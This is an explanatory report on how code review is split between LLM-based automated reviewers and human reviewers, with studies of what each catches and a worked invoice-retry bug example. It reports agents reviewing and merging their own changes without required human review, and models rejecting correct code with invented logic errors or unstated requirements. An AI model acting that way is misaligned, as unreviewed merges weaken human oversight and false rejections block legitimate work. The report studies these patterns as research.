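# What slips through when code review is split between automated reviewers and humans

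## How code review works when programs and people share it

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a proposed edit to a program before the edit becomes part of the shared code. Reviewers look for mistakes, and by reading one another's work they also learn how the whole system fits together. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM set out a form of review that consisted of a meeting with a moderator, assigned roles and a written checklist. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how these meetings gave way to email lists and then to web tools, where a colleague reads the edit alone, usually within hours to a day. At first, the programs used in review only built the software and ran tests. Now programs based on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, read the edit itself and write comments on it, and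 on some teams they determine whether a person needs to review it.

### One change, from submission to merge

An online shop's software might email an invoice after each sale, using an outside mail service. Sometimes the service fails to respond, and the invoice never goes out. To fix this, a developer, or an AI agent following a developer's instructions, edits a dozen lines so that the software tries up to three times to send the invoice. A proposed edit to a codebase, submitted for review, is called a *change*. GitHub, a site for hosting code, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

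Automatic checks usually come first. *Tests* are small programs that run the code and compare the result with what it should be, and on most projects a failed test blocks the change. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. If the shop's tests use a stand-in for the mail service that always answers promptly, they will never run the new lines. *Static analysis* checks code against a set of rules without running it. A typical rule flags a variable that the code uses before giving it a value. Kamalı and colleagues write that after Google built one such tool, FindBugs, into its review process, developers fixed more than 1,000 of the issues it flagged.

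An *automated reviewer* is a program that reads a change and comments on it or approves it. It is now usually an agent built on a large language model, meaning that the model can take steps such as searching the rest of the codebase before it comments or approves. GitHub offers one called Copilot, which comments on particular lines, labels each comment as high, medium or low severity, and where possible suggests replacement code that the author can accept with a couple of clicks. A *machine-cleared change* is one that the automated reviewer has approved or found no fault in.

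The human *reviewer* is normally a colleague who knows that part of the software. They read the changed lines and the author's description, often with the automated comments already on the page, and either ask for revisions or give *approval*, a recorded statement that the change may go in. Many projects require at least one approval from someone other than the author. Similarly, a developer who asks Copilot to write a change can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number. To *merge* a change, or "land" it as Meta calls it, is to accept it into the shared codebase.

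The new code then reaches users, often a small group first. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta watch logs and other measurements after release so that they can undo a bad change quickly. Undoing a merged change is a *revert*. A *production incident* is a failure in the live service serious enough for the company to record. Companies judge how well review is working by counting reverts and incidents, mostly because these counts are easy to collect, but both are rough measures. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautionary. If the shop sends eleven customers the same invoice twice and someone in support apologises to each of them, neither count includes the fault.

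### Four ways to divide the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the program comments and a person approves. Copilot works this way unless an administrator changes the settings, so its reviews do not count towards a project's required approvals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a similar tool, and *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". Before Anthropic introduced the tool internally, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments; afterwards 54% did. These are the vendor's own figures and they count comments rather than defects, but they suggest that a large majority of changes had been going through with little comment.

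Other teams let the program approve low-risk changes alone. This requires *triage*, which means deciding which changes a person must review and which may merge on automated checks alone. Triage can be based on the files a change touches, the kind of edit, or a *risk score*, a model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause harm after merging. Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to let Copilot give an approval that counts like a colleague's (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. Meta has a system of this kind called RADAR.

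*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier used at Anthropic to decide whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, so many changes may have no independent human reader. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the pipeline also includes tests, a separate security review and gradual release, so the revert rate alone cannot isolate the effect of doing without a human reader.

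A person can also review a change after it is merged. Meta permits this for some human-written changes. The author merges as soon as the automated checks pass, and a colleague reads the change later, so nobody has to wait. But any problem the colleague finds is already in the shared code, and other changes may already depend on it. In the shop's case, customers have already received duplicate invoices.

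Finally, AI agents can both write and review code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that grew from three engineers to seven and spent five months building an internal product of about a million lines, none of them written by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, reviewed its own changes, requested further reviews from other agents and revised the code until those agents had no more objections. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests this way. People could review them but did not have to, and agents often merged them. Lopopolo defends the policy on the grounds that when agents work this fast, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work, though he grants that it would be irresponsible on a slower project. His argument depends on mistakes being easy to correct, which is plausible for a tool with a few hundred internal users but much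 less so for software that moves money or sends out documents nobody can recall.

These arrangements can coexist in one codebase. A company might let a program approve spelling corrections, require a person to review any change that affects payments, and let agents run an internal dashboard by themselves.

### Why teams are dividing it

Code review used to keep pace with code writing without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). Coding agents now produce code far faster than anyone can read it.

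Meta has published some of the clearest figures. Adams and colleagues report that over one year, the number of lines in the average change merged by a human rose 105.9%, and changes per developer per month rose 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in changes per developer to AI agents. If the two averages covered the same set of changes, the average developer would be sending out roughly three times as many lines as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

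Growth at Anthropic has been steeper. Merges into its main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Wang. Anthropic had already called review a bottleneck when code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, and said reviewers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them closely. OpenAI now runs automated review on every internal pull request.

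Evidence from outside the large AI and internet companies comes mainly from surveys. LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated review and so has a commercial interest in customers worrying about a shortage of review capacity. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, in which 76% of developers could not verify AI-written code fast enough, has the same weakness because Sonar sells code-checking tools. Meta's internal records are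 better evidence that the shortage is real, but only for Meta.

In the same survey as the 47% figure, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Many organisations must therefore be doing both, so the 47% does not mean that half the industry has stopped reading its code. It is less certain how closely those developers read. Of the respondents, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

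### The four fates of a defect

Suppose an automated reviewer and a person both read the shop's invoice change, which contains several defects. Each reviewer either catches or misses a given defect, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | The person catches it | The person misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The automated reviewer catches it | The new loop makes four attempts instead of three. | An overnight job elsewhere in the codebase already repeats failed sends three times, so one invoice could lead to nine attempts. |
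| The automated reviewer misses it | The mail company asked the shop, by phone, to wait a minute between attempts. The new code does not wait. | The mail service sometimes sends the email but answers too late, so the next attempt sends a duplicate. |

The miscounted loop is a *diff-visible defect*, one that a reader can recognise from the changed lines alone. To find the clash with the overnight job, a reviewer has to look at another file. An agent that searches the codebase may do this, as may a careful colleague, but a hurried one may not. A colleague may also remember the phone call, whereas Lopopolo notes that Codex has no access to knowledge that exists only in chat threads or in people's heads. The same four boxes apply to a *maintainability issue*, a fault that makes code harder to understand or change without making it behave wrongly now, such as a misleading name for the new function.

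The late answer from the mail service is a *joint miss*, a defect that neither the automated reviewer nor the human reviewer catches. If the tests miss it too and the change merges, it becomes an *escaped defect*, one that has passed every review step. A defect can escape without being a joint miss when triage sends a machine-cleared change straight to merge. The missing one-minute wait would then escape too, because no human reviewer would be there to remember the phone call. Even a defect that is caught may not be repaired, since an author can dismiss a correct comment.

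*Recall*, the share of known defects that a reviewer finds, describes one reviewer at a time and is a poor guide to how many defects two reviewers both miss. Two reviewers with 60% recall each could together miss nothing, if each finds everything the other overlooks, or 40% of the defects, if they find exactly the same ones. The size of the bottom-right box therefore depends on how much their misses overlap, and a team can learn that only by checking both reviewers against the same defects. Few teams can do this, since only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that their organisations track escaped defects at all.

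### Where a shared pipeline can fail

Triage can fail by letting a harmful change skip human review. The invoice change is a likely candidate because it is short, touches one file and passes its tests. No later reader will correct the mistake unless somebody reviews the change after the merge. People are not obviously better at this sorting, since 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

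The automated reviewer can fail because it lacks a fact, as with the phone call, or because it has every relevant line and still does not flag the problem. It can also bury one important comment under a dozen trivial ones. (People can mislead automated reviewers deliberately too, but that is a security problem, separate from honest mistakes.)

Human reviewers usually struggle with too much code and too little background. Only 18% of the respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread. Reviewers are also prone to *habituation*, a gradual fall in scrutiny after many similar, mostly uneventful reviews.

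Even when each reviewer would do well alone, one can make the other worse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency* means checking less because one believes the aid is reliable. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help reported more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and they suggest that such help may draw attention to the easier problems. In the shop's case, the automated reviewer might point out that the loop runs four times. The colleague looks at the loop, agrees, asks for the fix and approves the change without considering what happens when the mail service responds late.

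## What human reviewers find and what they miss

Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than chose any other reason. The paper also classified 570 comments from the company's reviews, and only 78 (14%) concerned a defect. About twice as many suggested improvements that would not change the program's behaviour, such as deleting unused code or making a passage easier to read. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, whereas programmers and managers had hoped for more comments about design.

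### What reviews turn up

Researchers had seen a similar pattern in reviews that still ended in a meeting. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) studied a company that makes engineering design software. One of the researchers attended and recorded nine review meetings and classified the 388 defects that came up. A *functional defect* was one that might make the system fail when the code runs. All others were "evolvability defects", another name for maintainability issues. Excluding false alarms, 77% were maintainability issues and 23% were functional defects. In 23 reviews by students, the maintainability share was 85%.

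These percentages describe only the problems that reviewers found. Even reviewers who were excellent at spotting functional defects could produce these numbers if the code contained few of them. The company's developers had tried out their features before each review, which probably removed the most obvious failures.

In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) compared the code before and after each round of review and classified the edits, because programmers can dismiss reviewers' comments. Of the more than 30 projects they looked at that claimed to review every change, only two did. Between 69% and 81% of the more than 1,400 edits they classified in those two projects concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. Many corrected names or explanatory notes in the code. Programmers and reviewers agreed to drop 35% of the reviewers' suggestions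 in one project and fewer than 10% in the other.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Share concerning functional defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | One company, nine reviews | Defects raised in review meetings | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | 23 student reviews | Defects raised in review meetings | 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | Two open-source projects | Edits made during review | 19–31% |
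| Bacchelli and Bird | Microsoft | Comments, including replies | 14% |

The Microsoft figure is low partly because Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments, which excluded every case in which a reviewer pointed out a mistake and the author fixed it without replying. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, later found that 88% of single-comment threads at Microsoft were useful to the author, compared with 51% of longer threads. Comments about defects therefore probably made up more than 14% of Microsoft's review comments, though the other studies suggest they were still a minority.

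Maintainability issues can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same job, in which programmers took 28% longer to add features to the less maintainable system and 36% longer to fix errors in it. But a team that uses review mainly to protect its users from failures is relying on it to catch functional defects, which are the smaller part of what review finds.

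### How much reviewers miss

Measuring a reviewer's recall requires knowing which defects the code contains, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in twelve short programs and asked 29 developers to review the programs, sometimes starting from an automated review. In the 24 reviews they wrote from scratch, the developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues.

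The conditions were in some ways easier than real work. No program was longer than 528 lines or needed specialist knowledge, and the reviewers could run the code. But the researchers left out mistakes that are very easy to notice, such as ones that crash the program. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, and only 22% in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects. So the 50% is a rough figure for a mixture of problems in small programs, and recall for functional defects in a large codebase could easily be lower. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an older estimate that reviews catch 60% of product defects, but it comes from a time when review usually meant a formal inspection.

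Reviewers also noticed different things. Three developers separately reviewed a program that converts numbers between formats, and between them they raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented. This suggests that a second reader can add a good deal even when neither is especially thorough.

### Whether review keeps defects out of releases

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for the effect of review on released software in three open-source projects, the largest of which was Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects that developers fixed in it during the six months after a release. Then they compared these counts with how people had reviewed the component's changes before the release, controlling for other factors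 associated with defects, such as the component's size and number of earlier defects.

*Coverage*, the share of changes that were reviewed, helped to explain defects in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, reviewers had covered every change in 222 of the 254 components (87%) that later turned out to have defects, but they had done the same for about 90% of all components. Coverage can't distinguish defective components from the rest when nearly every change is reviewed.

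*Participation*, meaning how much reviewers engaged, seemed to matter more. McIntosh and colleagues counted changes that nobody had discussed, changes that only their own author had approved, and changes approved faster than a reviewer could read them at 200 lines an hour. More undiscussed changes were associated with more defects in all three releases that had enough data. The model predicted up to five additional defects in a Qt 5.0.0 component where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. This is a worst case, because the researchers rounded fractions of a defect up. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the work, linked reviewers' expertise to defects as well.

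Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and then on Google Chrome, and found that these results were fragile. The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other variables were in the model. Models with no review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects, size and authorship were much more dependable predictors.

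Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, which models how measures depend on one another, and found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files with a long history of defects. The lack of discussion may therefore result from a file's existing problems rather than cause its later defects.

Reviewers do catch functional defects before release, as the meetings and edits described above show. Krutauz and colleagues could not compare reviewed code with unreviewed code, because Chrome requires review for every change, and the number of comments on a change is a poor guide to how carefully anyone read it. Their results therefore don't show that review is useless, but they do undermine the idea that a team can tell how many defects its reviewers stop by looking at who approved what, and how quickly.

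### Why reviewers miss things

Reviewers have to understand a change before they can see what is wrong with it. Programmers interviewed by Bacchelli and Bird called this the hardest part of reviewing, and those who answered their survey said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other purpose of review. A reviewer without much time or background can still comment on names and layout, which may be one reason such comments are so common.

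Reviewers' comments are much more likely to be useful when they know the code. Bosu and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a comment had been useful to the author, largely by checking whether the code next to it changed afterwards, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32–37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65–71% when they had reviewed the file before. The share kept rising until about the fifth review and then levelled off.

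*Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* reports a similar pattern in Qt and in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. The larger the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it, the more likely the module was to have defects after release. The difficulties Krutauz and colleagues ran into are a reason for some caution here. Beller and colleagues, by contrast, found that who reviewed a change made no difference to the number of edits. But they tested this in a project with five active reviewers, who presumably all knew the code well.

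Large changes are also harder to review. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files. Beller and colleagues found that code authors made more edits during the review of large changes than of small ones, so reviewers don't seem to give up on large changes, but they have to spread the same attention over more code. At 200 lines an hour, the pace McIntosh and colleagues used as their limit, a 1,000-line change would take five hours to read, and few people will spend that long on a colleague's change.

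Reviewers also do worse when one change serves several purposes, according to earlier research summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a developer renames a function in 30 places and, in the same change, alters one condition. The reviewer has 31 edits to read, 30 of them harmless and nearly identical. They have to keep both purposes in mind and decide which one each line serves, and they can easily mistake the altered condition for another renaming.

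Splitting such a change is the obvious remedy, but it isn't always practical. In one project that Beller and colleagues studied, small, separate tasks often ended up in one review, partly because they changed the same files and reviewers worked file by file.

### A defect that needs a second file

Sometimes a reviewer can read every changed line carefully, understand all of them and still have no way of seeing the defect. Here is one version of the online shop's invoice change, which should try up to three times to send an invoice:

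```python
# invoices.py (the change)
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        mail.send(invoice)
        break
    except MailError:
        log.warning("Invoice not sent")
```

The loop runs at most three times. If `mail.send` works, `break` ends the loop. If it fails with a `MailError`, the program records a warning and tries again. This is a standard way to write a retry, and a reviewer who sees only these lines has good reason to approve them.

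The function `mail.send` is in another file, which the developer did not change:

```python
# mail.py (not part of the change)
def send(message):
    try:
        service.deliver(message)
        return True
    except ServiceError:
        return False
```

This function never raises a `MailError`. When the mail service fails, it handles the failure itself and returns `False`. The new loop ignores this value and reaches `break` after a single attempt. The customer still gets no invoice, and now the program doesn't record a warning either, because it never gets to that line. To fix the loop, the developer has to test the result, with `if mail.send(invoice): break`.

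A test might not help. If the developer believes that `mail.send` signals failure with a `MailError`, they'll probably write a stand-in for it that does the same. The loop then makes three attempts, and the test passes.

A colleague who wrote or recently reviewed `mail.py` might remember how it reports failure. Anyone else has to think of opening the file, and nothing in the change suggests doing so. One programmer told Bacchelli and Bird that even for a small change in unfamiliar code, a reviewer often has to "read through much more code than that being reviewed". In the same survey, 91% said that reviewing unfamiliar files takes them longer.

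Many bugs can't be recognised from the diff alone. To test automated reviewers, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in open-source projects, some during review and some after merging. They classed 46.1% as diff-visible, meaning that a reader could spot them without looking beyond the diff. Recognising the rest required checking another file, knowing something about the project or running the program. In two large company codebases, only 22.8% were diff-visible. A language model did this sorting and agreed well but not perfectly with people's judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap between the two settings is wide enough that it is probably real.

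### Security defects

A security defect often has no effect on anyone who uses the software as intended. Suppose the shop puts each invoice on a web page whose address ends in the invoice number. The page works for every customer who follows the link in their email. But if the code never checks who is asking, a customer who changes the last digit can read somebody else's invoice. The defect is a missing check, so there is no faulty line for the reviewer to notice. To find it, they have to ask what a dishonest or curious visitor could do, not just whether the page works as its author intended.

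Only five of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird examined were about security. A senior developer at Microsoft told them about reviewers who had "commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues". Neither the count nor the anecdote shows what share of security defects reviewers catch. The code may have contained very few security defects, or many that nobody saw.

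The 50% from Tufano and colleagues' experiment would be a poor way to fill the gap, because the planted issues were typical of ordinary review, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. A person could be good at finding all of these without ever thinking about an attacker.

### What review provides besides finding defects

Sixteen of the 17 people whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said they also reviewed code to learn or to teach. The code's author may hear about an existing function that does half the job, and the reviewer finds out how a part of the system works before having to change it. This hardly shows up in the written comments, since only 12 of the 570 were plainly about passing on knowledge.

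The developers whom Bosu and colleagues interviewed rated reviewers' questions about how the code works as "not useful" because answering them did not improve the change, though the reviewers who asked did learn something.

Over time, reviewing gives a team more than one person who can look after each part of its software. According to *Revisiting Code Ownership*, between 67% and 86% of developers in Qt and OpenStack had written none of a given module's changes but had reviewed 21–39% of them. A team that looked only at who wrote the code would overlook these reviewers if something broke while the main author was on holiday.

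Review also makes people accountable for what they change. Managers told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the software "secretly". One developer added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer on a change, just so everyone would know about it.

Code authors may be more careful when they know a colleague will read their work. One manager thought that having to explain code to peers raises its standard, and that this mattered even more than the result of the review. Consistent with this, Beller and colleagues found that between 10% and 22% of the edits made during review answered no written comment. In the project whose developers they could ask, almost all of these edits were the author's own idea. Such edits appeared only in tasks where a reviewer had asked for something else, so a request for one correction seems to have often led the author to check the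 rest again.

Like a human reviewer, an automated one leaves a record of its approval, and its comments might prompt a second look at the code. But if no person reads a change, no colleague learns from it, which affects later reviews. Bosu and colleagues note that many teams at Microsoft have new developers review code before letting them change it, and the study's figures suggest that people become good at reviewing a file largely by reviewing it. If a program approves all the routine changes to a team's payment code, the person called in to review a risky change may be reading that code for the first time.

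## What automated reviewers find and what they miss

An automated reviewer usually has no memory of earlier reviews, so unless the team supplies notes about the project, it has to work out how the software fits together by reading the code. But it can read much more than a hurried colleague would. On open-source projects, the best agents now find most of the bugs that people have confirmed, but they do worse on large company codebases. Some of the problems they report don't exist.

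### From the changed lines to a comment

On most platforms, opening a pull request starts the automated reviewer. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The tool gathers the changed lines, the surrounding code and information about which files depend on which, and a language model looks for problems. Some tools then discard likely false alarms and rank the remaining problems by severity before posting them as comments. RovoDev, which the software company Atlassian built and uses internally, also receives the change's title and description, the ticket that asked for the work and written guidelines on what to look for (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *RovoDev Code Reviewer*).

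An agent collects much of its material itself. In each turn, the model picks an action, such as opening a file, and reads the result before picking the next one. Yang and colleagues logged what ten models did while reviewing code. The agents usually began by using Git, the program that stores a project's history, to find what had changed. Reading and searching files made up 75% of all turns, and running code only 8%.

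In the shop's invoice change, the new loop never makes a second attempt. In a good run, the agent might list the changed lines and see that the loop calls `mail.send`. It would search for that function, open `mail.py` and find that the function returns `False` when the mail service fails, whereas the loop expects a `MailError`. To confirm the bug, it would write a short script in which the service always fails, and count one attempt instead of three. It would then comment on the line with `break` and rank this finding above a remark about the wording of the log message.

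Agents seldom run a script, although running code can settle questions that reading can't. In a task from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the project's code on some of them. For livestreams, the code could extract an identifier from only two of the nine pages tested. This was one of a few bugs that Opus 5 found by running code and other models missed. Opus 5's runs were also longer, with a median of 35 turns compared with 17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

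### A test made from confirmed bugs

Those results come from CRBugBench, the benchmark for which Yang and colleagues collected the 1,000 open-source bugs mentioned in the previous section. Each bug provides one review task, and the tasks cover 98 projects and five programming languages. Reviewers pointed out half of the bugs, and developers fixed them before the merge. The other half got through review and were reported and fixed later.

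For this second half, the researchers had to find the change that introduced each bug. Git records which change last modified each line, so they used the lines altered by each fix to find the likely source. This method can identify the wrong change, such as one that only reorganised the code, so a language model checked each match and removed doubtful ones. The researchers also inspected a random sample of 40 bugs from the whole collection and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected with the information available.

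They then applied the same procedure to two codebases at one company, which gave them another 800 tasks. These codebases average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects.

In each task, the agent receives a copy of the project with all later history removed, along with the change and its title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings, ranked by severity. A panel of three language models, each from a different company, compares each finding with the known bug and decides by majority vote whether they match. The researchers graded 40 reviews themselves and agreed with the panel almost perfectly.

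The main score is recall within the top five, the share of tasks in which one of the agent's first five findings identifies the known bug. Without the limit, an agent could catch more bugs by listing 50 suspicions, but few authors would read them all.

### How many bugs they catch

Between February and July 2026, the best score rose from 47.7%, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 71.9%, for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merge and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards.

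| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs people caught before merge, top five | 59.1% | 65.6% | 79.6% |
| Bugs people found after merge, top five | 36.4% | 49.0% | 64.2% |
| All bugs, first finding only | 36% | 37% | 42% |
| Findings per review | 2.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Cost per review | $1.22 | $1.77 | $2.97 |

The third row of figures shows recall if the author reads only the top finding. It rose by about 6 percentage points between the two Claude models, compared with 24 points for the top five findings. Opus 4.6 wrote a little over two findings per review, so it rarely used all five places, whereas Opus 5 usually did. Most of the gain therefore comes from bugs that the newer model reports further down a longer list. This is still a real gain for someone who reads the whole list, but they have more to read.

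Companies have released stronger models since, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, the review company that sponsored the LeadDev survey, found a gain of about 4% in labelled bugs caught with GPT-6 Astra. GitHub now offers a version of Copilot that runs eight review agents on the same change (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives Copilot's catch rate for critical bugs as 66.2% when it combines different models on a $3 budget, up from 61.3%. These figures can't be compared with the 71.9% because the companies used different bugs and different rules for what counts as a catch. They suggest that scores are still rising, but we don't know by how much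 on CRBugBench.

On the company codebases, the agents did up to 25.5% worse. Yang and colleagues tested four of the strongest models there, and newer models again did better than older ones. Part of the drop could be because the models may have seen the open-source tasks in training. Some of those tasks date back to 2015, and their bugs and fixes have been public for years. The company code was private, so scores on it are probably a better guide to how the same agent would perform for a business, at least one with similarly large software.

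### Which bugs are hard to catch

To see what makes a bug hard to catch, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature of a change or a bug matters when the others stay the same. The results are *odds ratios*, the numbers by which each feature multiplies the odds that an agent catches a bug. Those odds are the probability that the agent catches the bug divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3. A ratio below 1 means that agents catch such bugs less often. The last column below converts each ratio into a probability, for a bug that an agent would otherwise have a 50% chance of catching.

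| Feature | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger change (by one standard deviation) | 0.591 | 37% |
| Change mixes more kinds of content, such as source code, tests and configuration | 0.795 | 44% |
| Change fixes a bug, compared with adding a feature | 0.521 | 34% |
| Bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
| Bug is diff-visible | 2.621 | 72% |

The regression measures size on a logarithmic scale, so the first ratio applies to a change that is longer by a certain multiple, not by a fixed number of lines. The ratios multiply, so a bug-fixing change that is also one standard deviation larger has a combined odds ratio of about 0.31, which lowers a 50% chance to 24%. These are associations, and some unmeasured property of large or bug-fixing changes may explain part of them.

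It's not obvious why bug fixes are so hard to review, but Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent mainly checks whether the fix works and checks less for what else it might break. The shop's invoice change is hard for two of these reasons, because it is a bug fix and its defect can't be seen in the diff. Its main advantage is that it is only a dozen lines long.

Codebase size made no significant difference once the regression accounted for the size of the change, so the company codebases were probably not harder because of their size alone. Far fewer of their bugs are diff-visible, as the previous section described, but this explains only about 20% of the drop in performance. Yang and colleagues think much of the rest may come from the models lacking knowledge about the business and its systems that never appeared in their training data.

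Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, studied the kinds of bugs that agents report. They took the code of 20 open-source projects from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Then they asked agents to search the same code for bugs, a few files at a time. This is harder than reviewing a change because nothing indicates where to look, and the best agent found only 20.8% of the bugs. But the bugs the agents reported differ from those the maintainers fixed in a way that probably matters for review too.

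Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of what the agents reported and 9.9% of what maintainers fixed. Missing cases, where code fails to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support, made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes. Agents also reported fewer bugs that appear only in a particular environment, or that somebody has to notice by looking at the output, such as a badly drawn chart. A model can find a wrong comparison by reading the code, but a missing case isn't there to read, and people often learn about it when a user complains.

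### Opening the right file is not enough

Yang and colleagues also checked how far the agents got before they failed. Across six leading models, the agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and diagnosed the bug in 56.2%. In about 24% of runs, the agent commented on the file but missed the bug, and these runs make up more than half of all the failures. Opus 5 did better, commenting on the file in 91.9% of its runs and diagnosing the bug in 75%.

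The researchers' conclusion that agents fail at diagnosis, not at finding the code, seems a little too strong. A bug that a change introduces is usually in one of the files the change edits, so an agent will normally reach the right file just by reading the diff, but the evidence needed to recognise the bug may be somewhere else. An agent that read the shop's `invoices.py` but never opened `mail.py` would count as having reached the right file, and its failure would look like one of diagnosis even though it had never seen the line that mattered. When Yang and colleagues read individual cases, they found that many of the failures involved bugs that required knowledge from outside the diff to recognise, either about other parts of the project or about how an external library behaves.

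In other cases the agent had the relevant code but relied on what someone said it did. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the change contained a faulty condition, but a code comment and the change description both stated the behaviour the author had intended. Every model endorsed the condition. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the standard of correctness and checked other parts of the same file instead.

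These cases come from a close reading of 20 tasks, so they can't show how common the problem is. They are worrying mainly because it is natural to rely on descriptions and comments. Reviewers need them to know what the code is for, and they are usually accurate. But the author would presumably describe the shop's change as making the software try three times to send each invoice. A reviewer who takes this as a fact about the code, rather than the author's intention, has no reason to count the attempts.

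### False alarms

CRBugBench measures only whether an agent finds the known bug. An agent that also reported four mistaken findings would get the same score as one that reported only the bug.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often language models reject correct code. They asked five models whether a short function met a written requirement, using a correct and a faulty version of each function. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 35.9% of the correct functions in the largest set of exercises. It rejected 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and 87.9% when it had to explain its answer and propose a fix.

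Asking for more made GPT-4o stricter with faulty code, but this benefit was small compared with the increase in correct code it rejected. In that set, the number of faulty functions it accepted fell from 19 to zero when it had to explain its answers, and stayed near zero when it also had to propose fixes. The number of correct functions it rejected rose from 184 with the simplest question to 451 with the most demanding one. Other models reacted less strongly or less consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct functions with the simplest question and 62.3% with the most demanding one.

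Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half claimed a logic error that did not exist, often without giving an input that would make the function fail. Another 14.1% relied on an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

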